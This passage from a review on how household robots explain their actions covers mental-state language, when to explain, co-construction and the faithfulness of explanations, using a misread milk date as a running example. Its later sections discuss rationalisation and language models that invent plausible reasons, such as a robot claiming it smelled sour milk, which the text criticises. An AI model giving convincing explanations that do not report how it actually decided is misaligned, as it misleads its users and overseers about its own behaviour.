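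Even so, relatively few people expected the robot to talk about its program or sensors, including those who saw the least human-like one. They mostly expected it to mention its purpose, what it knew or something in its surroundings. This supports a weak form of the second premise, in which people explain robots much as they explain each other without necessarily thinking that robots have much of a mental life.

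### Are familiar terms the best ones?

The third premise is harder to test because an explanation can work well in several ways. It may be easy to follow, satisfy the explainee, or help her predict what the robot will do next. Kopecka and Such also note that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they would prefer or find most useful.

In the earlier study by Kopecka and colleagues, people found explanations that cited both a belief and a goal the most useful. However, the only explanations that cited neither simply restated the action, so participants did not rate any explanation such as "My date reader returned 3 March, and my program bins food after its date."

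The belief explanations did not need mental words either. One of them was "It was close to a usual mealtime." In the later study, the very similar answer "It was a regular meal time" counted as *not* implying any mental capacity. The ratings therefore show that people want to hear about the relevant circumstances and the purpose of an action, but not that they want the word "believed".

Kopecka and colleagues also asked people to rate how rational the robot seemed on a seven-point scale. If explanations work best when they fit the explainee's own view of the robot, people who see it as rational should find its reasons more useful. Those who rated the robot as more rational did find its reasons slightly more useful. Each extra point for rationality went with about 0.8 more points for beliefs and for goals, on totals that could range from 7 to 49. This association was no longer significant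 after the researchers subtracted each person's rating of the restatements, so it may partly reflect a general tendency to give high marks.

Familiar terms can also mislead people about a robot's abilities. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person and Pepper, a humanoid robot. While Pepper was looking away, the person moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. To explain Pepper's behaviour, 19% of the viewers attributed to it a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly work with beliefs about objects, not beliefs about what other people are thinking, so these viewers probably credited Pepper with an ability it lacked. These viewers were less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot in a bargaining task. This is only an association, since the researchers did not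 control which viewers attributed the belief to Pepper.

Most viewers did not make this mistake, and the experiment did not test whether mental language causes it, though it plausibly could. A flatmate who believed the milk had expired would change her mind after smelling it or remembering someone had bought it that morning, but the robot's belief may be a single number that no other information can correct. An owner who hears "I believed the milk had expired" may reasonably, but wrongly, assume that the robot considered other evidence.

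Thellman and de Graaf discuss a related difficulty, the *perceptual belief problem*. Robots perceive the world differently from people, so people may not know what a robot can detect. If the robot says it "saw" the carton, the owner may assume it also saw the "bought today" note on it.

Words for feelings carry a further risk because they suggest that the robot has experiences as well as information. Hardly anyone in Kopecka and Such's study expected such words, and only four answers mentioned a feeling. Kopecka and Such also cite evidence that people find it eerie when machines express emotions. Kaptein, however, argues that robots should be able to use emotion words in their explanations. These words might be useful for a robot that coaches children, but "I was disgusted by the milk" would tell the owner nothing useful about the misread date. The objection to words for feelings does not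 necessarily apply to words for beliefs, since a robot can store a false date without feeling anything.

### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a defence of mental language that does not depend on whether machines have minds. In Dennett's view, it is justified if it helps people to predict behaviour. Dennett distinguishes three strategies for making predictions:

- In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of nature and the physical state of the object, as when we predict that a roof will collapse under snow.
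- In the *design stance*, we use what we know about how the object is built or programmed.
- In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer. An opponent can't predict its moves from physics because its circuits are far too complicated, and its program may be too complicated as well. But she can work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. The intentional stance adds nothing to our predictions of a thermostat. We could say that it wants the room to be at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature has fallen, but we would predict the same thing from knowing that it turns on the heating below 73.

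By this standard, the case for mental language varies from robot to robot. A robot that sorts cartons by three simple tests is close to the thermostat, because the owner can learn the tests. A robot that plans a day of chores is closer to the chess computer. If the owner assumes that it wants the kitchen clean and believes there are crumbs under the table, she can expect it to move the chairs without knowing anything about its planner.

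Dennett's reply shifts the question to whether mental language does in fact help people to predict robots. Thellman and Ziemke concluded in 2019 that this was still largely untested, though there was plenty of evidence that people use such language. They blame part of the gap on researchers confusing four questions:

- Do robots have minds?
- Do people think that robots have minds?
- What mental states do people ascribe to robots?
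- Does ascribing mental states to robots help people to predict them?

Thellman and Ziemke recommend borrowing the *false-belief task* from developmental psychology. Suppose a participant sees a robot put the milk on the top shelf of the fridge and leave the room. Someone then moves the milk to the fridge door, and the participant predicts where the robot will look for it. If she says "the top shelf", she has based her prediction on the robot's false belief, because going by the milk's actual position she would have said "the door".

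A similar experiment could test explanations by having one group of owners read "I believed the milk had expired" and another read "My date reader returned 3 March, and my program bins food after its date." Both groups would then predict what the robot would do with a carton that smells sour but has a later date, or one whose date is smudged. If the first group predicted better, that would support the third premise much more strongly than usefulness ratings can. If that group predicted worse, Dennett's reply would count against mental language for that robot.

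### Beliefs and desires predict nothing by themselves

Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that most research has looked at only half of the intentional stance. Suppose the battery light on a robot vacuum cleaner comes on. An observer assumes that the robot believes its battery is low, believes that the charging station is in the kitchen and wants to recharge. She still can't predict what it will do until she also assumes something about how these states lead to action.

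Dennett assumes that the robot will do whatever is most rational. But he deliberately leaves rationality undefined, so two people who take the intentional stance may make different predictions. Datteri points out that an observer could instead assume a fixed rule, such as "If it wants to recharge and believes that the station is in room X, it turns towards room X." She would then be using mental terms without assuming that the robot is rational.

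The two assumptions often lead to the same prediction, but not always. Suppose the kitchen door is closed, and two observers attribute the same beliefs and desires to the vacuum cleaner. The observer who expects it to act rationally may predict that it will save its battery and call for help. The one who expects it to follow the rule will predict that it will drive up to the door.

This is a problem for the standard form of explanation, which gives a goal and a belief, such as "I wanted to clean the fridge, and I believed the milk had expired." The owner has to fill in how the robot gets from these to an action. If she fills in what a sensible person would do, she may expect the robot to ask before throwing out a full carton. The explanation would help her more if it added the rule: "When I am sure of the date, I don't ask."

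Datteri suggests adapting an experiment by Gergely and colleagues with one-year-olds to study what people assume about a robot's rationality. The infants repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path to its destination. One group saw it go round an obstacle, while the other saw it take the same detour when the obstacle was not in the way. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Infants who had seen the sensible detour were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it went straight. They seem to have expected it to act efficiently, not just to repeat its movements. A similar experiment could test whether a robot's owner expects it to act sensibly or to follow a routine, although efficient movement is only a small part of rationality.

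### Using mental terms without believing in a mind

Datteri, following Thellman and Ziemke, also distinguishes between using mental terms and believing that the robot has a mind. A person who says "the vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen" may mean it literally or may just find it a convenient way to describe what the robot is doing.

Questionnaires often can't distinguish between these two people. One of the most advanced, the Instance test, shows 34 short picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. In one, iCub hands a girl the ball she has pointed at, and participants move a slider between "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" and "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". Someone who prefers the first description may believe that iCub understands people, or may just find it a natural way to describe the scene. Datteri adds that the second description may also attribute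 something mental to iCub, because "tracked" may imply that it has an internal representation of the hand.

The argument for mental-state explanations requires only that people find them clear, not that they believe robots have minds. An owner who finds it absurd that a robot could have a mind may still easily understand "it believed the milk had expired." Evidence that people talk this way does not show that they believe robots have minds, let alone that robots have them.

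Thellman and Ziemke know of no evidence that people's views on whether a robot really has mental states affect how they predict its behaviour, though this partly reflects a lack of research. Those views could matter in other ways. An owner who took the robot's desires literally might feel guilty about switching it off, or blame the robot, rather than its manufacturer, for the milk. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, considers it ethical for people to attribute intentions to artificial agents as long as it is clear that the agents are artificial.

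### What a robot can reasonably say

The evidence does not support the conclusion that robots should always explain their intentional actions by beliefs and desires. The first two premises are fairly well supported, but the evidence for the third is mostly usefulness ratings from studies that did not offer a good mechanical explanation as an alternative. Another problem is that the owner will draw some false inferences from familiar words.

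A robot can reasonably explain an intentional action by what it believed and wanted if this helps people predict correctly what it will do. It has no comparable reason to claim feelings. If describing its beliefs and wants would lead people to expect too much of it, the robot should also explain how it differs from a person.

For a BDI robot, "believed" and "wanted" at least correspond to items in the program. A robot with a learned policy may contain no such items, so the case for using these words depends even more on whether they help people predict what it will do. Someone would have to test that with users, because a description can sound natural and still lead to bad predictions.

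The household robot could say, "I was clearing out old food, and I believed the milk had expired because my camera read the date as 3 March. I can't smell milk, and I don't ask when I'm sure of the date." The first sentence uses ordinary terms but also gives the source of the belief, so the owner can check the carton. The second corrects two assumptions she might make from the word "believed". The robot could also leave that word out and say only that its camera had read the date as 3 March. She would still learn that the date might be wrong, and nothing in the studies so far suggests that she would understand the robot less well.

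## When to explain, which part of the robot, and to whom

A well-worded explanation of a misread date helps the owner only if it comes at a good moment and concerns the part of the robot that went wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Explanation Types and Need Indicators in Human–Agent Collaborations*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on agents that work with people, asking which kinds of explanation matter in such work and what creates the need for one.

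They distinguish *introspective* explanations, which are about the agent, from *assistive* ones, which help the user with her own task. "I binned the milk because I read the date as 3 March" is introspective. An assistive explanation would be the robot telling the owner, as she sorts the fridge herself, that the date on the carton has the day before the month. Anjomshoae and colleagues would not count the second as an explanation, because it tells her nothing about the robot.

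### Which part of the robot

In their study of household questions, Wachowiak and colleagues mention that they had also sorted existing methods by the part of the robot they explain, such as vision, navigation or manipulation. The table applies this division to the milk example and adds planning.

| Part | Its job | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Turns the photograph into a date | "I read the date as 3 March, from these marks on the carton" |
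| Planning | Chooses the action | "I was clearing out old food, and I believed the milk had expired" |
| Navigation | Drives from the fridge to the bin | "I went round the table because a chair was in the way" |
| Manipulation | Grips and lifts the carton | "I held the carton by the top because the sides were wet" |

Researchers have typically built a separate explanation method for each part of the robot. For motion, Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, developed contrastive explanations of why the planner returned one path rather than the one the user expected. Such an explanation could help an owner who wonders why the robot went round the table.

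Sorting explanations by part of the robot is convenient for engineers, but a question that seems to be about one part may have its answer in another. "Why did you bin the milk?" sounds like a question about planning, but the planner worked correctly and the error was in reading the date. A planning explainer would report the robot's belief about the date and leave out the misreading.

*Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026) describes a logging system that attaches records from every part of the robot, such as heat maps from the vision system and feedback from navigation, to the individual steps of the robot's plan. When the user asks a question, a language model picks the relevant steps and combines their records into one answer. In the milk example, the model would have to pick the step in which the robot read the date, although the owner mentioned only the bin. The researchers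 tested the system on 180 questions about six plans.

### What creates the need

The taxonomy groups the reasons for needing an explanation by whether they centre on the agent's behaviour, the user's state of mind or something external.

| Centre of the cause | Example with the milk |
|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour | The robot bins a carton without asking, though it usually asks |
| The user's state of mind | The owner thinks the robot can smell whether milk is fresh |
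| An external entity | A flatmate has told the robot to clear out the fridge |

A single incident can belong to more than one group. The robot misread the date, the owner believed that the milk was fresh, and the dairy may have printed the date badly. The grouping is still useful to a designer because the robot needs different capabilities to notice each kind of cause. Noticing an external cause requires sensors and a record of who gave which order, and noticing a false belief requires some idea of what the owner thinks.

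A robot's own mistakes can be the hardest for it to notice. A robot that drops a carton can detect the fall, but this one was sure of the date and did exactly what it had planned, so the afternoon looks like a success in its records. The owner's reaction may be the only sign that something needs explaining.

### Direct and indirect triggers

Krause and Vossen (2020) argue in *When to explain* that robots miss many occasions to explain if they wait for questions. They call a question or command a *direct* trigger and contrast it with *indirect* triggers, which the robot has to infer.

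| Trigger | Their classification | Example with the milk |
|---|---|---|
| Command or question | Direct | "Why is the milk in the bin?" |
| Urgency | Direct | The owner is about to drink milk that the robot believes has gone off |
| Confusion | Indirect | She looks into the fridge and frowns |
| The agent's uncertainty | Indirect | The date is smudged, and two readings are equally likely |
| Conflicting mental states | Indirect | She thinks the robot can smell milk |
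| Conflict of interest | Indirect | She knows the date has passed but wants the milk for pancakes |
| Lack of trust | Indirect | She has started checking the bin every evening |

Urgency fits oddly in the direct group, since nobody asks for anything and the robot has to notice the danger itself. Krause and Vossen also discuss mistrust mainly as a reason people ask questions, which would make it a cause of direct triggers. The useful distinction seems to be between requests the robot receives and needs it must work out.

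Conflicting mental states can come from a *misunderstanding* or a *misconception*. In a misunderstanding, one side fails to convey what it meant. For example, the robot says "the milk was old" and the owner thinks it means the milk had curdled. A misconception is a false belief about the world, such as the belief that the robot has a sense of smell. The robot can correct a misunderstanding by rephrasing what it said, but to correct a misconception it has to provide a new fact.

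Krause and Vossen list signs of confusion that a robot could look for, including lowered eyebrows with tightened eyelids, the direction and length of a person's gaze, the position of her shoulders and a scratch of the head. In speech, a rising tone can indicate uncertainty, and "um" indicates more uncertainty than "uh". This evidence comes mostly from people talking to each other or learning on a computer, and Krause and Vossen had not yet built a robot that used these signs.

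Some of these signs are easy to misread. *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (2023) gives an example in which a robot behaves unexpectedly and the user can't follow what it is trying to do. She smiles and looks at the robot, as a satisfied user might, rather than asking for clarification.

*Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) asked people online what might indicate that they need an explanation. It lists 17 indicators in users' behaviour, 8 in system events, and 14 in emotional states or physical reactions. Designers can test these indicators, but the list relies on self-reports, and people may not know what facial expressions they make when they are confused.

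In *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking* (2025), an eye tracker recorded where people looked while they cooked with an agent in a virtual kitchen. According to STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak contributes to IEEE and Springer journals* (2025), they looked more at the agent when it made a mistake, and looked around the kitchen when they didn't know how to do the task themselves. The researchers trained a program to recognise these patterns, which could help a robot choose both when to explain and which type of explanation to give. A person who stares at the robot probably wants an introspective explanation, while one who searches the worktop may want an assistive one.

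In a real home, the robot would also have to be in the room to see that the owner is puzzled. The owner may discover the missing milk while the robot is charging in the hall, or may see the carton in the bin and work out what happened without looking puzzled on camera.

### When people want an explanation

In *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) asked 186 people how a robot should communicate in different situations. Each participant saw 16 videos of seven types. The examples below apply these types to the household robot and do not describe the videos.

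| Situation | Videos | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 4 | It puts the fresh milk in the fridge |
| Error | 2 | It drops the carton |
| Inability | 2 | It can't reach the top shelf |
| Uncertainty | 2 | It doesn't know where the milk belongs |
| Suboptimal behaviour | 2 | It takes a needlessly long way to the fridge |
| Norm violation | 2 | It interrupts a conversation to report on the milk |
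| Unforeseen circumstances | 2 | A chair blocks its way |

In one video, the robot tried to grasp a box and threw it off the table. After each video, participants rated six possible responses by the robot from 1 ("completely disagree") to 5 ("completely agree"): apologise, explain why it had acted as it did, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or continue without comment.

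Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot did its job successfully. The other responses were useful in far fewer situations. People wanted an explanation significantly more in some situations than in others.

The exception for success fits the low importance people gave to why-questions about household robots, since most of those robots did what people expected. People seem to have little interest in a robot's reasons until something goes wrong.

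An apology may not be a safe default, since it did well in only some situations in the survey. In *Influence of different explanation types on robot-related human factors* (2024), people rated apologetic explanations of how a robot navigates poorly on every factor measured, whereas explanations that cited a constraint on the robot generally did well. An apology such as "I'm sorry about the milk" would give the owner no reason to expect that the next carton is safe.

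Participants in the video survey judged each response after a short clip, so they could approve of an explanation without having to hear the robot explain itself every day, as an owner would. The survey also can't show what people want when an error looks like a success. A viewer who saw the robot check a carton of milk and drop it in the bin would have no reason to want an explanation unless she knew the milk was fresh.

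A robot could also use a language model to decide how to respond. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 written descriptions of the same videos. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of the human participants for explaining why (0.81) and for asking for help (0.94). However, the language models they tested tended to give higher ratings than people did, particularly for saying what is happening or what comes next, so a robot that followed these ratings would talk too much.

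GPT-4 did worse with frames from the videos than with written descriptions, partly because it couldn't describe half of the scenes correctly. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so its trouble with video is weak evidence of what a robot could do now. Its preference for extra talk reflects its judgement rather than its vision, so designers should check for it in newer models too.

How long an explanation should be also depends on when the robot gives it. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi asked 85 people to judge a robot that folded and moved clothes, sometimes making mistakes. Short explanations given while the robot worked scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations given when it changed its plan. Explanations given while a robot works should therefore be brief, but people may accept more detail when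 it changes its plan.

### A kitchen robot that explains surprises

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) studied when a robot should explain itself and what the explanation should include. In their main example, a user asks a robot to load the used cups on the table into the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table, but it first drives to the dishwasher and opens it.

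Thirty-three students, researchers and academic staff were shown a picture of a kitchen and given descriptions of up to six tasks in which the robot did something unexpected. For each task, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they would like an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5.

More surprised participants were much more likely to want an explanation. The fitted relationship is

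odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30ˢ

where s is the surprise rating. This corresponds to a probability of 42% for people who were not at all surprised (s = 1), 71% for s = 2 and 89% for s = 3. Surprise explains a good deal, but the 42% suggests that a robot that waits for surprise will miss some people who would have liked to know.

The 95% confidence interval for the figure of 3.30 is wide, from 1.93 to 5.62. It probably should be wider, because the 120 answers came from 33 people and the analysis seems to treat each answer as coming from a different person. The study also included no routine actions for comparison.

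The six explanations differed in content. The examples in this table illustrate each type for the dishwasher.

| Content | Example | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Key circumstances | "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it before I fetch the cups" | 4.38 |
| Key circumstances and an unnecessary further action | The same, followed by "and then I will drive to the table" | 4.06 |
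| Many current beliefs | "The cups are on the table, the dishwasher is closed, and I can't open it with my hands full" | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | "I will open the dishwasher, fetch the cups, load them and close the door" | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | "I am tidying the kitchen" | 1.59 |
| The action | "I am going to the dishwasher" | 1.53 |

Explaining the goal probably did poorly in this kitchen because the user had set the goal herself and learned nothing from hearing it again. Kaptein and colleagues' participants, the families at the diabetes camp, mostly preferred goals to beliefs, perhaps because they may not have known what the robot was trying to teach. An explanation is probably useful to the extent that it supplies information the person lacks, which for the woman with the cups was that the door was closed.

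Wang and colleagues did not report significance tests for these averages. The gap between the top two could be due to chance, but the gap of almost three points between key circumstances and goals probably isn't.

### How the robot detects a surprise

Based on these results, Wang and colleagues wrote two algorithms for BDI robots. The first decides when to explain. For every action a, the robot stores N(a), the set of actions that the user expects to follow it. N(open the fridge) might contain "take out the milk". The robot then proceeds as follows:

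1. When it adopts a plan, it goes through the steps and compares each action with the next one.
2. If the next action is not in N(a), the robot marks it for explanation.
3. It adds that action to N(a), on the assumption that the user will expect it from now on.
4. It gives the explanation just before it carries out the marked action.

Designers can start with pairs of actions that usually go together, such as opening a door and driving through it. They can also give each user a separate N. A flatmate who told the robot to clean the kitchen expects it to go there, while the other flatmate may wonder why it is leaving the living room.

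Explaining before the action gives the user a chance to stop it. If the robot had messaged its owner before it dropped the carton, she could have replied that she had bought the milk that morning. *Timing Matters* reports that earlier research found benefits for trust and understanding when explanations came before the action, but the best moment to explain remains unclear, especially when the person's mental workload varies.

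The second algorithm builds the explanation. Every plan π in a BDI robot has a set of conditions γ(π) that must hold before the robot adopts it, and one plan can be part of another. In the example, opening the dishwasher is part of storing the cups.

1. The robot collects the conditions of the current plan and of all the plans above it. This gives a set Γ = ⋃ γ(π), which includes "the dishwasher is closed".
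2. Starting with the surprising action, it looks for the first step that will change one of these conditions. That step is "open the dishwasher".
3. It reports Γ and the steps up to that point, and leaves out everything that comes later.

The result is something like "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it." (The published formula collects conditions only from the plans above the current one. The accompanying text includes the current plan as well, and the example seems to need it, since the closed door is a reason for opening the dishwasher rather than for storing cups.)

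The method is simple enough to add to an existing robot, but it reports every condition in Γ, including those that the chosen step doesn't change. The explanation stays short in the small example, which has two levels of plans, but with five or six levels it could turn into the long list of beliefs that participants found less useful.

Detecting surprise from the order of actions also fails in the milk example. Suppose the robot has thrown out expired butter and yoghurt in front of its owner. "Drop the item in the bin" is now in N(read the date), so the robot will bin the fresh milk without comment. This would surprise her because she knows the milk is fresh, but the robot has no record of that. Step 3 also causes errors when she is out, because the robot adds the action to her expectations even if she didn't see it.

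Wang and colleagues ran both algorithms in a simulated household but did not have users judge the resulting explanations. They plan to try the method on real robots with a broader range of people.

### Accurate description or joint construction

So far, the robot has decided on its own what its owner needs to hear. Researchers disagree about whether this can ever be enough. One side holds that an explanation is complete when it accurately describes how the system works. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz take a similar position in *Explaining In Time*, arguing that a social robot's explanations must accurately represent how it came to act, what purpose the action served, and which norms it took into account. They don't deny that people's questions matter, but they judge an answer by how accurately it describes the robot's operation.

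Under this standard, an engineer can check a description against the logs just once, because the owner, her flatmate and an accident investigator would all hear the same one. If the robot produced a new explanation in each conversation, it would be harder to establish afterwards what it had told people and whether that was right.

The other side holds that explainer and explainee build an explanation together, which its supporters call *co-construction*. They make three main objections to the first view. First, a description written without regard to the listener ignores the fact that the same sentence may satisfy one person and baffle another. Second, adjusting the description to a fixed profile of the listener doesn't solve the problem, because her understanding changes during the conversation. Third, it may be unclear at the start what needs explaining. The owner may begin by asking about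 the milk and realise halfway through that she is bothered by the robot's habit of acting without asking.

On this account, the explainer needs two skills. *Monitoring* means watching for signs of what the other person has and hasn't understood. *Scaffolding* means giving temporary help just above her present level, as an adult does with a child who is learning a task. Supporters describe the process with two quantities that change over time. G(t) is what the explainer wants the explainee to understand at time t, and M(t) is the explainer's estimate of what she understands so far. The explainer's next move depends on the difference between them:

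Δ(G(t), M(t))

If the owner nods when the robot says "the date had passed", the robot can stop explaining. If she frowns, it lowers its estimate M and shows her the photograph. If she says she doesn't care about the date and wants to know why it didn't call her, G has to change as well.

The milk example is a good argument for co-construction. At first, neither the robot nor its owner has the full explanation. The robot believes that the date is 3 March, and the owner knows only that she bought the carton that morning. Once she tells the robot this, it can check the photograph again and discover the misreading. An accurate report of the robot's beliefs and goals would have omitted the misreading, because the robot didn't know about it.

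Defenders of the first view can reply that the conversation only helped to find the cause. The misreading happened in the vision system before anyone discussed it, and the photograph and the logs are enough to establish whether it happened. That seems right, and it suggests that the two sides are partly answering different questions. An explanation should include only accurate statements about the robot, but their accuracy doesn't determine which ones to include, in what order, or when the listener has heard enough.

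The evidence for co-construction comes mostly from studies of people. Clark and Krych found that pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. This shows how much people rely on feedback in joint tasks, but the task was not explanation, and supporters of co-construction acknowledge that they know little about which kinds of scaffolding work in explanatory conversations. Encouragingly for robots, Howley and colleagues observed that students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher, perhaps because they felt less pressure to show that they had understood.

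Existing robots can hold only simple versions of such a dialogue. The robot in *Self-Explaining Social Robots* answers questions by filling in templates. When a user asks what it is doing, for example, it answers "I am driving to the charging station." If she then asks for more detail, the robot looks up which type of explanation it gave last and extends it. The user can steer the conversation this way, but she has to monitor her own understanding, because the robot doesn't estimate it.

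### Does fitting the explanation to the person help?

Both sides could accept some *personalisation*, which means choosing the content or form of an explanation for a particular person. *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* (2022) cites several works for the claim that explanations tailored to non-experts reduce their uncertainty and make robots easier to understand. In one of these works, Langley and colleagues defined explainable agency and set it as a task for researchers, but they didn't test whether tailoring works.

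Direct evidence on whether different people prefer different explanations is mixed. Experts and novices differ in the explanations they prefer and the questions they ask, but the children and adults at the diabetes camp differed little. In the video survey, Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant correlations between the responses participants preferred and the characteristics they tested, such as general attitude towards robots, even with 186 people.

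A person's existing knowledge therefore seems a better basis for personalising explanations than age or attitude to robots. The dishwasher study fits this pattern, since explaining the goal was useless to a user who had set it. But nearly all these studies asked people what they preferred. To show that personalisation helps, researchers would have to give some people explanations chosen for them and others explanations chosen for somebody else, then test what both groups had understood.

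### Interruptions and data

A robot that explains without being asked will sometimes interrupt a person who isn't confused. Suppose a robot checks its owner's face 1,000 times in a week, and she is confused 20 of those times. A detector that recognises 80% of real confusion, and mistakes an ordinary expression for confusion 10% of the time, would trigger 16 useful explanations and 98 useless ones. Only 14% of the explanations would be useful. When confusion is this rare, even a detector that sounds fairly accurate can produce mostly false alarms.

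The algorithm for surprising actions has a similar problem in its first weeks. If the sets of expected actions start empty, the robot explains every new combination. With 20 kinds of action, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different actions. Many would never occur, but the owner would still hear many explanations of the obvious. If the robot kept a separate set for each flatmate, each of them would go through the same process.

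Personalisation also requires information about the user. The smart-home system in *Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems* adapts explanations to the user's profile and past behaviour and to the current context. King's College London describes a project that uses people's gaze, facial expressions or heart rate to predict when they need explanations. STAI CDT points out that collecting such data for each new setting and group of users takes a lot of work. In a home, it also means monitoring people's faces with a camera all day.

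A robot that tracks which actions each person has seen also records who was in which room and when. Visitors may never have agreed to be recorded this way.

The robot could avoid some of these drawbacks by sending its owner a short note that it has thrown out one carton of milk, with the photograph attached and the reasons available if she wants them. It would need to know only where to send the note, and wouldn't have to recognise her expression. She could ignore the notes on most days, and on the day of the misreading she would have the photograph she needed.

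## Whether an explanation must report how the agent decided

The owner can check the date from a photograph of the carton, but she can't tell from it whether the robot acted on the date. She depends on the robot's answer for that. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the behaviour, and *plausible* if the explainee finds it convincing. Suppose the robot says it threw out the milk because "it smelled sour". People often throw out milk for this reason, so she may well believe it. But the robot has no sense of smell, so this can't be why it acted.

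A faithful answer can also fail to convince. If the robot replies that it read the date as 3 March, and she finds "13 March" on the carton in large, clear print, she may doubt that a camera could misread it. If the print were smudged, the same answer would satisfy her. The answer is faithful in both cases because it reports what happened inside the robot, but its plausibility depends on what the explainee knows.

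Being faithful to the robot's reasoning is also different from being right about the milk. "I believed the milk had expired" is faithful even though the milk was fresh. If the milk had been off despite its date, "the milk had gone off" would be true, but it still wouldn't be the robot's reason.

### Giving the account a person would give

Rosenfeld and Richardson made faithfulness a condition of transparency, but Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) deliberately did not require it in *Rationalization*. They define *rationalisation* as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a person had done the same thing, whether or not the agent decided that way.

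Ehsan and colleagues start from the observation that people don't always have full conscious access to their reasons. When pressed, people make up a plausible account on the spot, and others accept it as giving some insight. Ehsan and colleagues expect machines that do the same to be easy for non-experts to understand, pleasant to work with and quick enough to answer in real time. They acknowledge that a system may have to add a more accurate explanation when someone needs one.

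They tried this with the arcade game Frogger, in which the player has to get across a map of cars and floating logs:

1. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which gave the researchers 225 remarks attached to particular actions.
2. The researchers turned these remarks into a grammar that produces similar sentences for any situation in the game.
3. They trained a neural network to translate from the game to the sentences. Its input was the state before the move, the move and the state after it.

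On three maps, the network produced the right kind of sentence in 69% to 80% of test cases, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common kind.

An explanation is "right" here if it matches what a person would have said in that situation. The network received no information about how the agent chose its move, so two agents with completely different policies would give the same explanation whenever they made the same move.

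In a second experiment, people compared three robots that played identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed the numerical values it assigned to its options. People found the rationalisations the most satisfying. However, none of the robots gave a faithful explanation in ordinary words, so we don't know whether people would have found one just as satisfying.

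The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. A person's rationalisation is informative because the speaker resembles the listener, and people's usual reasons for an action are a fair guide to why this person did it. Ehsan and colleagues chose Frogger partly because learning algorithms do not learn to play it as people do. A human player's account is therefore a poor guide to why that agent acts as it does.

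A household robot could learn to mention smells in this way. If engineers trained it on recordings of people thinking aloud as they cleared out their fridges, it would hear many remarks about sour milk. It would then make similar remarks when it threw out milk, and its owner would have no reason to suspect that it had used its camera to decide.

### Answers written from the robot's logs

Many newer systems use a language model to answer questions but give it records of what the robot did. They typically work as follows:

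1. While the robot works, its components write entries in a log.
2. When someone asks a question, a program retrieves the entries that seem relevant.
3. It puts them in a prompt together with the question, and often the robot's plan and some examples of good answers.
4. The language model writes the answer.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes systems that give the model other kinds of records: a BDI agent's mental state, a profile of the user, or the robot's whole *behaviour tree*, a branching structure of checks and actions that determines what the robot does next.

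For the milk, the log might contain these entries:

| Time | Component | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Vision | Date on carton: 3 March (confidence 0.97) |
| 14:02:12 | Planning | Carton expired; put it in the bin |
| 14:02:15 | Navigation | Chair in the way; new route round the table |
| 14:02:31 | Arm | Carton released over the bin |

A language model could write a faithful answer from this log, but it could also invent something at several points. If the vision system had recorded nothing, the model would have only the fact that the carton counted as expired, and might write that the robot had smelled it. If the program retrieved the entry about the chair, the model might make the chair part of the reason for throwing away the milk. Even with the right entries, the model has to supply the connections between them, because the log mostly records what happened and in what order. It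 might write "I went round the table so as not to spill the milk", which fits the log, although the robot went round because of the chair. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations* points out that nothing guarantees that a language model's explanation matches the reasoning in the behaviour tree.

The older alternative is a template, such as "I put the [item] in the bin because I read its date as [date]." The robot can't mention a smell unless a programmer has written a sentence about smells. A template can still be unfaithful if the programmer attaches it to the wrong cases. For example, this one would be false for a carton that the robot binned because it had been open for nine days.

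In 2024, LeMasurier and colleagues compared explanations of robot failures written from templates with ones generated by language models. According to *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations*, people found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the result may not hold for current ones. The result also concerns how people perceived the explanations, not whether the explanations were faithful.

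Designers can combine the two approaches by having another program choose the facts and using the language model only to word them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) does this with an ontology. One of the explanations it produced ran to 941 words and was very hard to read, and the researchers advise anyone who uses the method to inspect the explanations and adjust the prompts.

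### HEXAR: choosing one explainer

HEXAR, the January 2026 architecture that Love and colleagues built for their household robot, reduces invention by limiting what each explainer has to deal with. An explainer e is a pair

e = ⟨f_e, V_e⟩

V_e is the set of events it observes, such as messages from the navigation software. The function f_e takes the user's question and some context, including the robot's task and whether each skill succeeded, and returns an explanation. A selector chooses the explainer in two stages:

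1. It checks the last plan. If the plan was invalid or a skill failed, it picks the explainer for that part of the robot.
2. If nothing failed, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

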